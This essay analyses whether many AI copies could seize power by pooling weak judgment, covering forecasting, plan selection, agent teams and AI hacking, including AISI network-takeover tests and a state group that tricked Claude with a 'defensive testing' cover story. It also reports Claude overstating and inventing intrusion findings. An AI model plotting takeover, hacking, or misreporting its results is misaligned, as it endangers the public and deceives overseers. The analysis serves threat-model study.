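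Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters in 2024 had worked largely alone, with few chances to update their answers, although earlier research found that teams do better. The company also suspected some AI systems of copying market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. It also cited a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market at predicting US interest-rate decisions, and said superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the same decisions. The company has an interest in the answer, but its complaint about the 2024 baseline is fair, and the institute plans to collect new human forecasts this autumn.

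The Metaculus Cup avoids that problem because people and AI systems compete at the same time. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. During the summer Cup, Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 15% chance of winning it, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On September 5, an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

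One tournament involves plenty of luck, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Together with the other results, though, the win shows that AI is roughly as good as very good human forecasters on questions a few months ahead. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which fails only if AI becomes much better than that. It fits less well with the expectation that AI would remain worse than people at this kind of judgment.

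Part of the improvement in judgment may come from labor. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen writes that he considers AI's judgment generally worse than people's, but that an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. He now thinks that people often use judgment as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do. If so, some of what looks like judgment in a seizure of power may also be research that copies of an AI can divide among themselves, such as reading everything a general has written before deciding whether to approach him.

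### How much room is left?

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, also by Alexander, tries to estimate how much better the best possible forecaster could be than today's. It considers an event that a market gives a 50% chance and that later happens. Rough comparisons with past improvements in forecasting and with computer chess suggest that the best possible AI would have given the event a chance between 54% and 62%. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will eventually go far beyond the best humans.

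Daniel Reeves argues for a lower ceiling, citing a 2010 study he helped run in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6% on football games and film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep their games unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. Governments are not set up this way, but plotters and the people trying to catch them do try to be unpredictable to each other, so a coup may be more like a football game than an election is.

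Even gains of 4 to 12 percentage points in accuracy compound over a series of linked judgments. If the chance of getting each of five judgments right rose from 80% to 84%, the chance of getting all five right would rise from 33% to 42%. At 92% each, it would be 66%. Nobody knows whether better forecasting would improve choices by as much, but a low limit on the accuracy of each prediction would not make strategists equal over a whole campaign.

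There is also evidence that skill can extend the horizon. The Hindustan Times article describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Barak and Edelman claim only that the advantage eventually disappears, so this finding is consistent with their argument. But the further away the horizon is, the less their argument limits a plotter, because the decisive stage of many plots lasts weeks or months.

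AI has not passed an equivalent test over a period of years. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks human judgment is still better over longer periods, although nobody has had time to test this rigorously.

Existing tests also leave out most of what a strategist needs to know. Besides whether a general will rebel this year, a plotter wants to know whether the general would rebel if approached in March, and whether he would report the approach if he refused. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, another of Alexander's posts, says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters. Researchers at the institute are now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations,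 because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

Companies that build AI forecasters already have a limited version of this. They can wipe a system's memory, show it only old information and ask it to predict events that have since happened, as many times as they like. The system can then practice predicting without waiting for events to unfold, which partly answers Barak and Edelman's point about training. But the records contain only the results of choices people actually made, so they cannot show what the general would have done if someone else had approached him.

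### Acting without predicting

Even if there is a ceiling on prediction, a strategist who can influence events does not need to predict them so accurately. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that tiny uncertainties make the ball's path unpredictable after about twelve bounces, which limits how well any intelligence can play. But it also notes that professional players score by avoiding the parts of the table where they can't predict the ball. They catch it with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them.

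A critic argued in a comment on the essay that fast control, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, yet fairly simple controllers can contain it by reacting very quickly. A pendulum can balance upside down without any prediction if its pivot vibrates fast enough. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* made a similar point about the weather, which people handle partly by forecasting and partly by preparing for whatever comes.

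*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, because if unpredictability made planning useless, humans could not plan either. This is a good reply to the claim that chaos makes superhuman strategy impossible, but it doesn't address Barak and Edelman's narrower claim that more intelligence brings less and less benefit.

Accumulating resources is another way to act without detailed predictions. In the comments on Barak and Edelman, Vanessa Kosoy objected that chaos theory's usual results concern systems that stay within a limited range of states, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time. Barak replied that a simple rule predicts the steady growth about as well as a complicated one, and that the rest is noise. Even if that is true for forecasting the economy, someone trying to seize power could use the steady growth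 to build up money and technology first, and choose an ally once the situation was clearer.

How well this works depends on what the actor already controls. A pinball player has flippers, can see the whole table and faces no opponent, while a secret plotter has few ways to intervene, cannot ask openly what is happening and faces opponents who are also trying to steer events. AI copies that think ten times faster than people would react sooner, but they might still have to wait a week for a general's answer. The government has much less need to predict what a general will do, because a president who appoints the wrong one can dismiss him a month later. A plotter who approaches the wrong one may be arrested the same day.

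## Can many copies together supply the judgment that one copy lacks?

Many copies with mediocre judgment could try to make up for it in two ways. They could draft many plans and carry out only the best one, or they could all consider the same question and act on their average opinion. Both kinds of work can be split among copies with almost no coordination. If either method works well enough, more copies can substitute for better judgment, and defenders of the volume view can answer their critics without denying that judgment matters.

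### Drafting many plans and keeping the best

Suppose the quality of the copies' plans follows a normal distribution, with most plans close to average and very good ones rare. About 1 plan in 740 is more than three standard deviations better than average, 1 in 32,000 is more than four better, and 1 in 3.5 million is more than five better. If the copies draft their plans independently and can always recognize the best one, the best of 10 plans is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than the average plan. The best of 1,000 is 3.2 better, and the best of a million is 4.9 better. Going from a thousand plans to a million therefore takes a thousand times as much drafting and increases the best plan's margin over the average by about half.

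But the copies cannot see how good a plan is before they try it. They have to score each plan and hope that the one with the highest score is close to the best. Let ρ be the correlation between a plan's score and its true quality, so that ρ is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for a useless one. If scores and quality both follow normal distributions, and we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, then

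quality = ρ × score + error

where the error is unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score favors neither positive errors nor negative ones, so the chosen plan's error is zero on average. This gives

expected quality of the chosen plan = ρ × expected best of N

| Plans drafted | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
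| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

An evaluator whose ratings have a correlation of 0.95 with the plans' actual quality does as well choosing among ten plans as one with a correlation of 0.3 does choosing among a million. Drafting many plans therefore shifts the need for judgment from the copies that write the plans to the copies that choose among them.

A weak evaluator also makes the copies overconfident. With a thousand plans and a correlation of 0.3 between score and quality, the winning plan's score is 3.2 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only about 1.0 above average. The plan has roughly a 16% chance of being worse than a typical one. Plotters who trusted the score might act when they should have waited.

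Nobody has measured this correlation for plans to seize power, but it must vary greatly between kinds of decision. A copy that writes a program to break into a computer can run it on a test machine to see whether it works, so the correlation is close to 1. If the copy instead proposes approaching a particular general, it has no such test and can only reread the proposal and think about it.

The calculation also assumes that the plans are independent. If any two plans have a correlation of 0.5 in quality, because the copies keep coming up with variations on the same idea, even a perfect evaluator's best of a thousand drops from 3.2 standard deviations above average to 2.3. On the other hand, a bell curve may understate the value of searching. If a few plans are far better than the rest, a larger search is more likely to produce one, but the evaluator still has to recognize it.

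### Averaging many opinions

The copies could try to improve their scores by averaging many copies' judgments of each plan. This works well when their mistakes are unrelated, because overestimates cancel out underestimates, but correlated errors do not cancel.

Let v be the variance of one judge's error, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The variance of the average of N judges' errors is then

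v × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be v/N. Comparing the two shows that N judges with correlated errors are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent judges. As N grows, this number approaches 1/r and stops there.

| Judges | Worth at r = 0.01 | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
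| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies count as two independent judges, and so do a million.

This limits how much a vote could help with the five linked judgments of the previous section. If each copy is right 80% of the time and the copies make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote among many copies is almost always right. But suppose all the copies share the same misconception on 15% of questions and make their other mistakes independently. A vote can then raise the chance of getting each judgment right from 80% to at most 85%, and the chance of getting all five right from 33% to at most 44%, however many copies vote.

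The copies can also combine the two methods. Suppose that one copy's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true quality of plans, and that a thousand copies each score the same thousand plans, which takes a million readings. If their errors are independent, the averaged scores are almost perfect, and the chosen plan is 3.2 standard deviations better than average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the averaged scores have a correlation of 0.70 with quality, and the chosen plan is 2.3 standard deviations better than average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the averaged scores have a correlation of only 0.41 with quality, and the chosen plan is 1.3 standard deviations better. A single copy's scores would have given 1.0, so the other 999 readings of each plan add only 0.3. The value of a million copies as judges therefore depends almost entirely on how correlated their errors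 are.

### How far do copies share their mistakes?

Some of a copy's errors are random. Language models usually generate words partly by chance, so two copies can answer the same question differently, and averaging many copies' answers removes this kind of error. Copies also share errors that come from their training, because they run on the same weights.

Missing information causes a third kind of shared error. If only the general knows how he feels about the president, every copy has to guess, and so would a human plotter. Even a million copies can't learn his feelings by guessing from the same inadequate evidence. They would do better to divide up the search for more evidence, and having seen different evidence should also make their mistakes less similar.

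In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) argues that the way language models work makes their ideas alike. During training, a model learns frequent patterns quickly and rare ones poorly. When it writes, it gives high probability to common continuations, and it still mostly picks from those when its settings add randomness. McBride concludes that models are very good at expressing what people typically write about a subject but filter out the rare combinations from which new ideas often come.

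McBride argues from how models are built and does not measure how much a thousand copies' plans would differ. He says that the center of gravity is relative to the prompt, which suggests that giving each copy different instructions should partly remedy the problem by producing more varied plans. But if he is right about the tendency, it hurts plotters more than it hurts most users. A government could ask its own copies of the same model how someone might try to overthrow it, and it would then prepare first for the plans that the plotters' copies were most likely to produce.

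*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the outputs of agents on the same team were. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, their average similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.50, depending on how the team was organized. This measure differs from the r in the formula because two agents that are both right also give similar answers. Teams with a similarity above 0.5 were slightly less successful, but the correlation was weak (−0.14).

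Kim and colleagues found little benefit from combining different models in a preliminary experiment with 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing test, although using different models should make the judges more independent. Mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model when one agent coordinated the others. They scored 2.0 points higher when the agents debated as equals, but the researchers attributed most of that gain to the stronger model. The loss of ability from including weaker models seems to have outweighed the benefit of variety.

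Outside opinions have another drawback for copies that are plotting in secret. A different developer's model might judge the general more independently, but it might also report the plot.

### What teams of agents gain and lose

Voting is the simplest way for copies to work together, and it works best on short questions. Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, cite earlier results in which five agents reached 89% on a test of small programming problems. Each agent could answer in one go, and voting corrected individual errors. The researchers suspected that teams would do worse on long tasks in which agents act, see what happens and act again, and they compared single agents with teams on six tests of this kind.

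The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and covered 260 combinations of models, tests and ways of organizing the agents. In an independent team, the agents worked alone, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator gave out subtasks and checked the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debated each other. A hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct messages between agents. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as a single agent, about 4,800 tokens per trial on average.

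| Test | One agent's success rate | Change with a centralized team | Change with an independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 32% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so the centralized teams raised the rate on financial analysis from 35% to 63%. The average change over all the tests and kinds of team was −0.3%.

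Financial analysis was easy to divide. A single agent searched for news and then for company filings, and covered neither in much depth. In a team, one agent could study the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the company's operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. Decentralized teams gained 75% and hybrid teams 73%, almost as much as centralized ones.

In the planning test, agents had to craft objects in the video game Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the third was necessary. The other two and their messages used up the team's budget. Even the best kind of team, the hybrid, did 39% worse than a single agent.

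This result fits the judgment view, but Minecraft crafting is a poor model of a conspiracy. The teams lost because they split up a job of three short steps that didn't need to be split up. Choosing an ally also takes several steps in order, but each step may involve weeks of research. A team might do well on the research, as it did in financial analysis, and then leave the choice to a single copy.

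Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work the agents' mistakes caused as they passed from one agent to another. Independent teams had 17.2 times as much of this extra work as a single agent. Centralized teams, where the coordinator could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer, had 4.4 times as much. These figures measure computation, estimated from the agents' transcripts. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Independent teams, for example, failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%. This error amplification did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

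The results also give some evidence on whether the leader's quality matters more than the workers'. On the web-browsing test, Kim and colleagues built centralized teams that combined strong and weak models. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong coordinator. This counts against the judgment view, at least for looking things up on the web. The coordinator in that test mainly hands out searches and combines the results, and a badly chosen search only wastes some time, whereas a bad decision during an attempt to seize power could get people arrested.

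#### How far the results reach

The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict success from the AI model's ability, the task and how the team coordinated. It explained about 37% of the variation in results held back for testing (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, using only the AI model's general ability, the number of agents and the number of software tools they could use, explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full model did better at picking the best way to organize the agents, choosing correctly for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it was poor at predicting success rates on a kind of task that was not in the data used to fit it.

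The best-supported finding was that extra agents help least where one agent already does well. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, teams usually did worse. But a low success rate did not guarantee a gain. Single agents scored below 45% on three of the tests, and teams improved on them by more than a tenth only in financial analysis.

Two of the tests used only 20 tasks for each combination, which left an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way. All the AI models are now at least a year old. Each team also had to share one agent's computing budget, whereas each copy in Karnofsky's scenario would add its own computing. The experiment therefore addresses only the narrower question of whether a user with a fixed amount of computing should split it between several agents.

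Kim and colleagues tested no more than nine agents together. One of Google's weaker models did best with seven, and a stronger one did best with fewer when its agents debated as equals. The agents' total number of turns grew faster than the size of the team, and the researchers project about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one.

#### When more agents pay for themselves

Two other studies from 2026 looked at larger or better-organized teams. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library catalog. The number of tokens used per agent fell until teams had around eight agents, then rose. Eight is not necessarily the best team size, because total token use rose with every agent added and the researchers did not measure whether larger teams built better applications.

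*SquidAgent*, the paper that described how parallel workers have to rediscover what a lone agent already knows, also offers a remedy. Its system starts each worker as a continuation of the coordinator's conversation, so the worker inherits everything the coordinator has learned. This would save most of the 500,000 worker-days that a million copies would otherwise spend orienting themselves. Before the workers start, the coordinator also writes down shared conventions, such as names and formats, so that their results will fit together.

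The system then runs a group of subtasks in parallel only if it expects that to be faster, including the time needed to make the results consistent. On nine writing and programming tasks, it finished 2.2 times as fast as Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, with about the same quality. The researchers chose the tasks themselves and used another AI model to grade the results.

One of the tasks was a mathematics reference book with six chapters and four appendices that referred to one another. The system worked fastest when it wrote the chapters in parallel and the appendices one at a time. Writing the appendices in parallel as well cut the speed from 45–51 words per second to 34–41. *SquidAgent* gives the appendices to a single agent because they are tightly coupled.

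Wu and colleagues also designed a team with a central coordinator, but it was less successful. The team completed 86% of the required features of five web applications, compared with 82% for Claude Code, and took about a third longer. In both studies, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the researchers decided what the agents should build or find out, so none of these results shows whether a team would choose a better aim or ally than a single copy.

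### Experiments with AI as a strategist

Business researchers have begun to test AI on strategy. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, summarizes several of their studies. It also cites earlier research suggesting that models can write and assess business proposals about as well as experienced professionals. That research concerned how plausible the proposals were, and plausible proposals may still fail.

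Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam tested both generating options and choosing among them. They asked people and eight language models to find analogies for business problems and match them correctly. People often overlooked valid analogies but rarely used a wrong one. The models found most of the valid analogies, but often added others that sounded coherent and did not fit. In terms of the earlier calculation, the models generated plenty of candidates but evaluated them poorly. Copies of a model searching for precedents for a planned coup would probably miss few relevant ones, but they would also collect many irrelevant ones and have trouble telling the two apart.

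Kanis and colleagues studied people who used a language model to think through a strategic problem, sometimes under time pressure. The model led them to consider more aspects of the problem, but in less depth, and it did not improve their foresight. The study mainly tests idea generation, and it suggests that having more ideas doesn't automatically lead to better choices.

AI did better at choosing in a test by Kumar and colleagues, who trained machine-learning models on a long record of company acquisitions and had them predict how the stock market would react to new ones. The models outperformed human decision-makers. But the market's reaction comes quickly and is easy to measure, and there are a great many past acquisitions to learn from. A plotter has far fewer coups to study, and their circumstances vary more.

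Allen and McDonald's test came closest to a whole campaign. They had language models run simulated businesses, making irreversible decisions over several periods with delayed and unreliable feedback. The models had improved greatly overall, but the latest ones were worse than their predecessors at handling uncertainty. The models could not act as agents, and the simulation had no real competition between players and no politics. It therefore left out opponents who hide their intentions, which is what makes choosing an ally in a coup so difficult.

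The introduction argues that companies will first hand strategic decisions to AI where they can measure its performance, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Generating many plans and selecting the best also depends on measuring performance. A developer with records of ten thousand past acquisitions can test which copies score proposals accurately, then use their scores to search a large number of new ones. Without such a record, the copies can't tell which of them are good evaluators and which are only confident.

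#### Learning only from what was tried

Trial and error would give the copies a record of their own. Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, built a mathematical model of an industry in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its strategy. They made generous assumptions about the agents' abilities. Each agent has a catalog of possible business models, which can number in the trillions, and can plan as far ahead as its memory allows. In each period it chooses a business model, observes the results and updates its beliefs.

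Neshenko and Ryall prove that the agents' predictions about the strategies they follow eventually become almost perfect, and that each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs. But an agent sees results only for the strategies it has chosen. If it starts out with too low an opinion of an excellent strategy, it may never try it and discover the mistake. Even agents with a trillion strategies in their catalogs can stop exploring long before they have tried them all, and so miss good ones they wrongly dismissed.

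The paper notes that purely human organizations fall into the same trap, so it isn't specific to AI. The problem is worse for a seizure of power, because the firms in the model can try something new every year and survive a bad result, whereas plotters may get only one attempt. Copies could learn from harmless attempts, such as small deals with people who know nothing of the plot, but they would learn little about how anyone behaves when facing prison or a share of the government.

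#### Getting everyone to follow one plan

Once someone has chosen a plan, a large population may have an advantage in carrying it out. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) uses the economist Eric van den Steen's definition of strategy, "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices." In Gans's model, an organization makes several decisions and gains something for each one that is right on its own, and something more for each pair that fit together.

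A simplified example shows how much the second part can matter. Suppose the organization makes five decisions and gets one point for each right decision and one for each of the ten pairs that fit together. If five copies decide separately and each is right 80% of the time, they average 4 points for the decisions. With many options for each decision, their choices will almost never fit, so they get almost nothing for the pairs. Now suppose one copy decides first and announces its choice, and the other four choose options that fit it and one another. They get all 10 points for the pairs and an average of 0.8 for the first decision, even if the other four decisions are wrong when judged separately.

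The first copy's announcement helps only if the others act on it. In Gans's model, people with the same information can still disagree about what is best. A strategist then needs either enough credibility to persuade them or enough authority to overrule them, and authority matters most when people agree least. Gans expects AI strategists to be credible where there is plenty of data and to struggle where a decision rests on personal judgment, but he assumes this and does not test it.

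Copies of the same model would probably disagree with one another much less than people do, so they could follow a single plan with little persuasion or enforcement, although their human allies would still need convincing. But the same similarity makes even a million copies bad at correcting one another's judgment. If the copy that announces the plan has chosen the wrong general, the others are likely to agree with that choice.

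## How far does hacking divide among many AI copies?

Hacking should be one of the activities where extra AI copies help most, because they can test an attack on software before using it. Hacking is also important to the volume view, because the copies in Karnofsky's scenario break into computer systems as a step toward overpowering everyone else.

Hackers have to find software flaws, chain several into an intrusion that reaches the systems they want, and choose whom to attack and why. These tasks differ in how well they divide among AI copies.

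### Finding flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they used it to search widely used programs for unknown flaws. They first had the model rate each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Then they gave each copy a different file, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws and reported any it found. A final copy judged whether the reported flaws were real and important.

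The copies searching for flaws did not need to communicate, so the work split almost entirely into independent tasks. Assigning them different files also kept hundreds of copies from finding the same flaw. But a program has a limited number of files worth searching, and once those are covered, extra copies mostly repeat others' work.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that processes video, cost about $10,000. At $20 a run, a million runs would cost $20 million, which many governments and large companies could afford.

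The search works because its results are easy to check. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for a type of flaw that an automatic tool can confirm very reliably, so the copies could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked. Severity is harder to judge, but human experts who reviewed 198 of the reports gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

The quality of the model also mattered. The researchers ran two earlier Anthropic models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Each model reached the third of five severity levels only once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten targets. In another test, one of the earlier models turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Someone with the older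 model might match that by making about ninety times as many attempts, but only if the older model was capable of all those attacks.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and that through most of 2025 reports of such discoveries came in single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found over 500, and Mythos Preview found thousands. This growth came from both better models and more searching, so it does not show what extra copies of a single model would add.

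### Checking and repairing them

Finding flaws this quickly created a backlog. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By late May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

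| What had happened to the serious flaws by late May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| The model reported them as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Humans checked them | 1,752 |
| Humans confirmed that they were real | 1,587 |
| Humans confirmed that they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched them | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Many of the reports were also recent, so more patches were on the way. But VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that five months into the project only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer and 202 had been fixed. In records that VulnCheck quotes, Anthropic calls independent human review "the rate limiting step."

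The backlog is partly due to a shortage of skilled people. Checking reports is easy to divide. Anthropic shared most of it among six security firms, and more firms could have checked more reports. Repairs are harder to divide because a project may have only a few people who know its code well. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Once the search was faster, the slower stages of checking and repair limited the overall speed, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

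In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds details and asks readers to trust it. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look impressive, although the outside firms' checks offer some protection against exaggeration. If Schneier is right about the other models, the volume view gains some support, because many more people could already run a search like this one.

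### Defenders can run the same search

A program's owners can divide its files among AI copies just as an attacker can. They also have the source code, don't have to hide, and can search new code for vulnerabilities before releasing it. Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give defenders this advantage before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from earlier automatic testing tools. But they think attackers could have the advantage for a while if developers release such models carelessly.

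But an attacker may need only one flaw, while defenders have to fix nearly all of them. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. The defenders have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one, and the attackers have a 50% chance of finding each one. If the two searches are independent, there is a 5% chance that the defenders miss a given flaw and the attackers find it. The attackers then have over a 99% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defenders missed.

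If attackers and defenders use the same model, their searches are unlikely to be independent. Copies of one model probably notice and overlook many of the same flaws, so the defenders will already know about most of what the attackers find. Shared blind spots therefore protect the defenders, even though they make a million copies poor at correcting one another's judgment. This protection depends on the defenders searching first and installing their patches before the attackers arrive. An attacker running the same search could still find and exploit a flaw in the weeks or months between the defenders discovering it and fixing it.

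How long that gap lasts depends heavily on who controls the code. In three weeks, companies using an Anthropic tool based on a generally available model patched over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was faster than the open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

### Chaining flaws into an intrusion

A single flaw rarely gives an attacker control of a whole network. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into attacks and combine them into complete chains.

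The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models on a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates this would take people about 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, which means the seven unfinished ones averaged about 18. The next best model averaged 16. On separate expert-level tasks that each test one skill, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

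Hacking through a chain of machines is largely serial work, because access to one machine may reveal how to reach the next. Extra copies can still help within a step, for instance by searching different parts of a machine for a way into the next one.

Small differences in reliability also add up over 32 steps. If each step had the same chance of success, finishing 30% of attempts would require about 96.3% reliability at each one. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, which would require about 98.4% per step. Some steps are harder than others, so these figures only illustrate how a modest improvement at each step could double the number of completed chains. With only ten attempts, luck may also explain some of the difference.

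The later version also finished a second network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, finished the 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt used up to 100 million tokens, and AISI found that models kept making progress as they used more tokens. This supports giving each copy more time as well as running more copies.

#### Repeated attempts

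Copies can also make up for unreliability by trying again. In AISI's simulation, this carried no danger for the attacker because the networks had no active defenders and the models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The models also started with access to the network, so the tests did not cover getting in.

Defenders who notice failed attempts can make retrying much less useful. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until it either succeeds or fails in a way that the defenders detect, after which they shut it out. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that defenders detect a failed one, then

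chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that defenders detect a failed attempt | Each attempt succeeds 30% of the time | Each attempt succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 94% |
| 50% | 46% | 75% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% |

When defenders detect half of failed attempts, unlimited retries raise the weaker attacker's chance of success only from 30% to 46%. Also doubling its success rate per attempt would raise that chance to 75%. Against undefended networks, the weaker attacker can make up for its lower skill by retrying.

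A large population gains more by attacking many networks at once. A thousand copies with a 30% success rate, each attacking a different and equally weak network, would take over about 300 of them. This suits someone who wants a lot of stolen computing power and doesn't care whose it is. Someone who needs a particular military network gains much less from the other 999 attacks, and those attacks could alert its defenders.

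### Choosing whom to attack

AISI gave the models a network and a goal, but real attackers have to choose their own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how one group divided this work between people and AI. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used copies of Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

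Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic's shorter summary lists perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The copies did not need to know the campaign's purpose. The operators told them they were doing defensive testing and gave them small tasks that looked harmless individually.

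The operators spent very little time making decisions. In one example the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, and in another the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one person could supervise about twenty to thirty intrusions at once. A few people who knew what they wanted could therefore direct a great deal of labor, which fits the judgment view, and their decisions hardly slowed the work.

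The operators may have needed extra time to check the AI's claims. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret it had discovered. These errors are a nuisance in a single intrusion, but someone supervising thirty could easily approve one based on a false claim.

It is harder to tell how much the human decisions contributed. In most of them, people approved something the AI had recommended, and an AI might have approved the same things. Choosing the targets required more judgment because their value depended on what the group's sponsor wanted to know. But Anthropic's account shows only that people kept this choice for themselves, not that Claude would have chosen badly or that choosing better targets would have helped the group more than running ten times as many copies.

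Outside specialists were skeptical of Anthropic's account. CyberScoop reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized it for lacking transparency and for describing things attackers could already do with existing tools. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value." Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations recognize the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that defenders therefore could not find out whether they had been victims too. Anthropic also had to correct its initial claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

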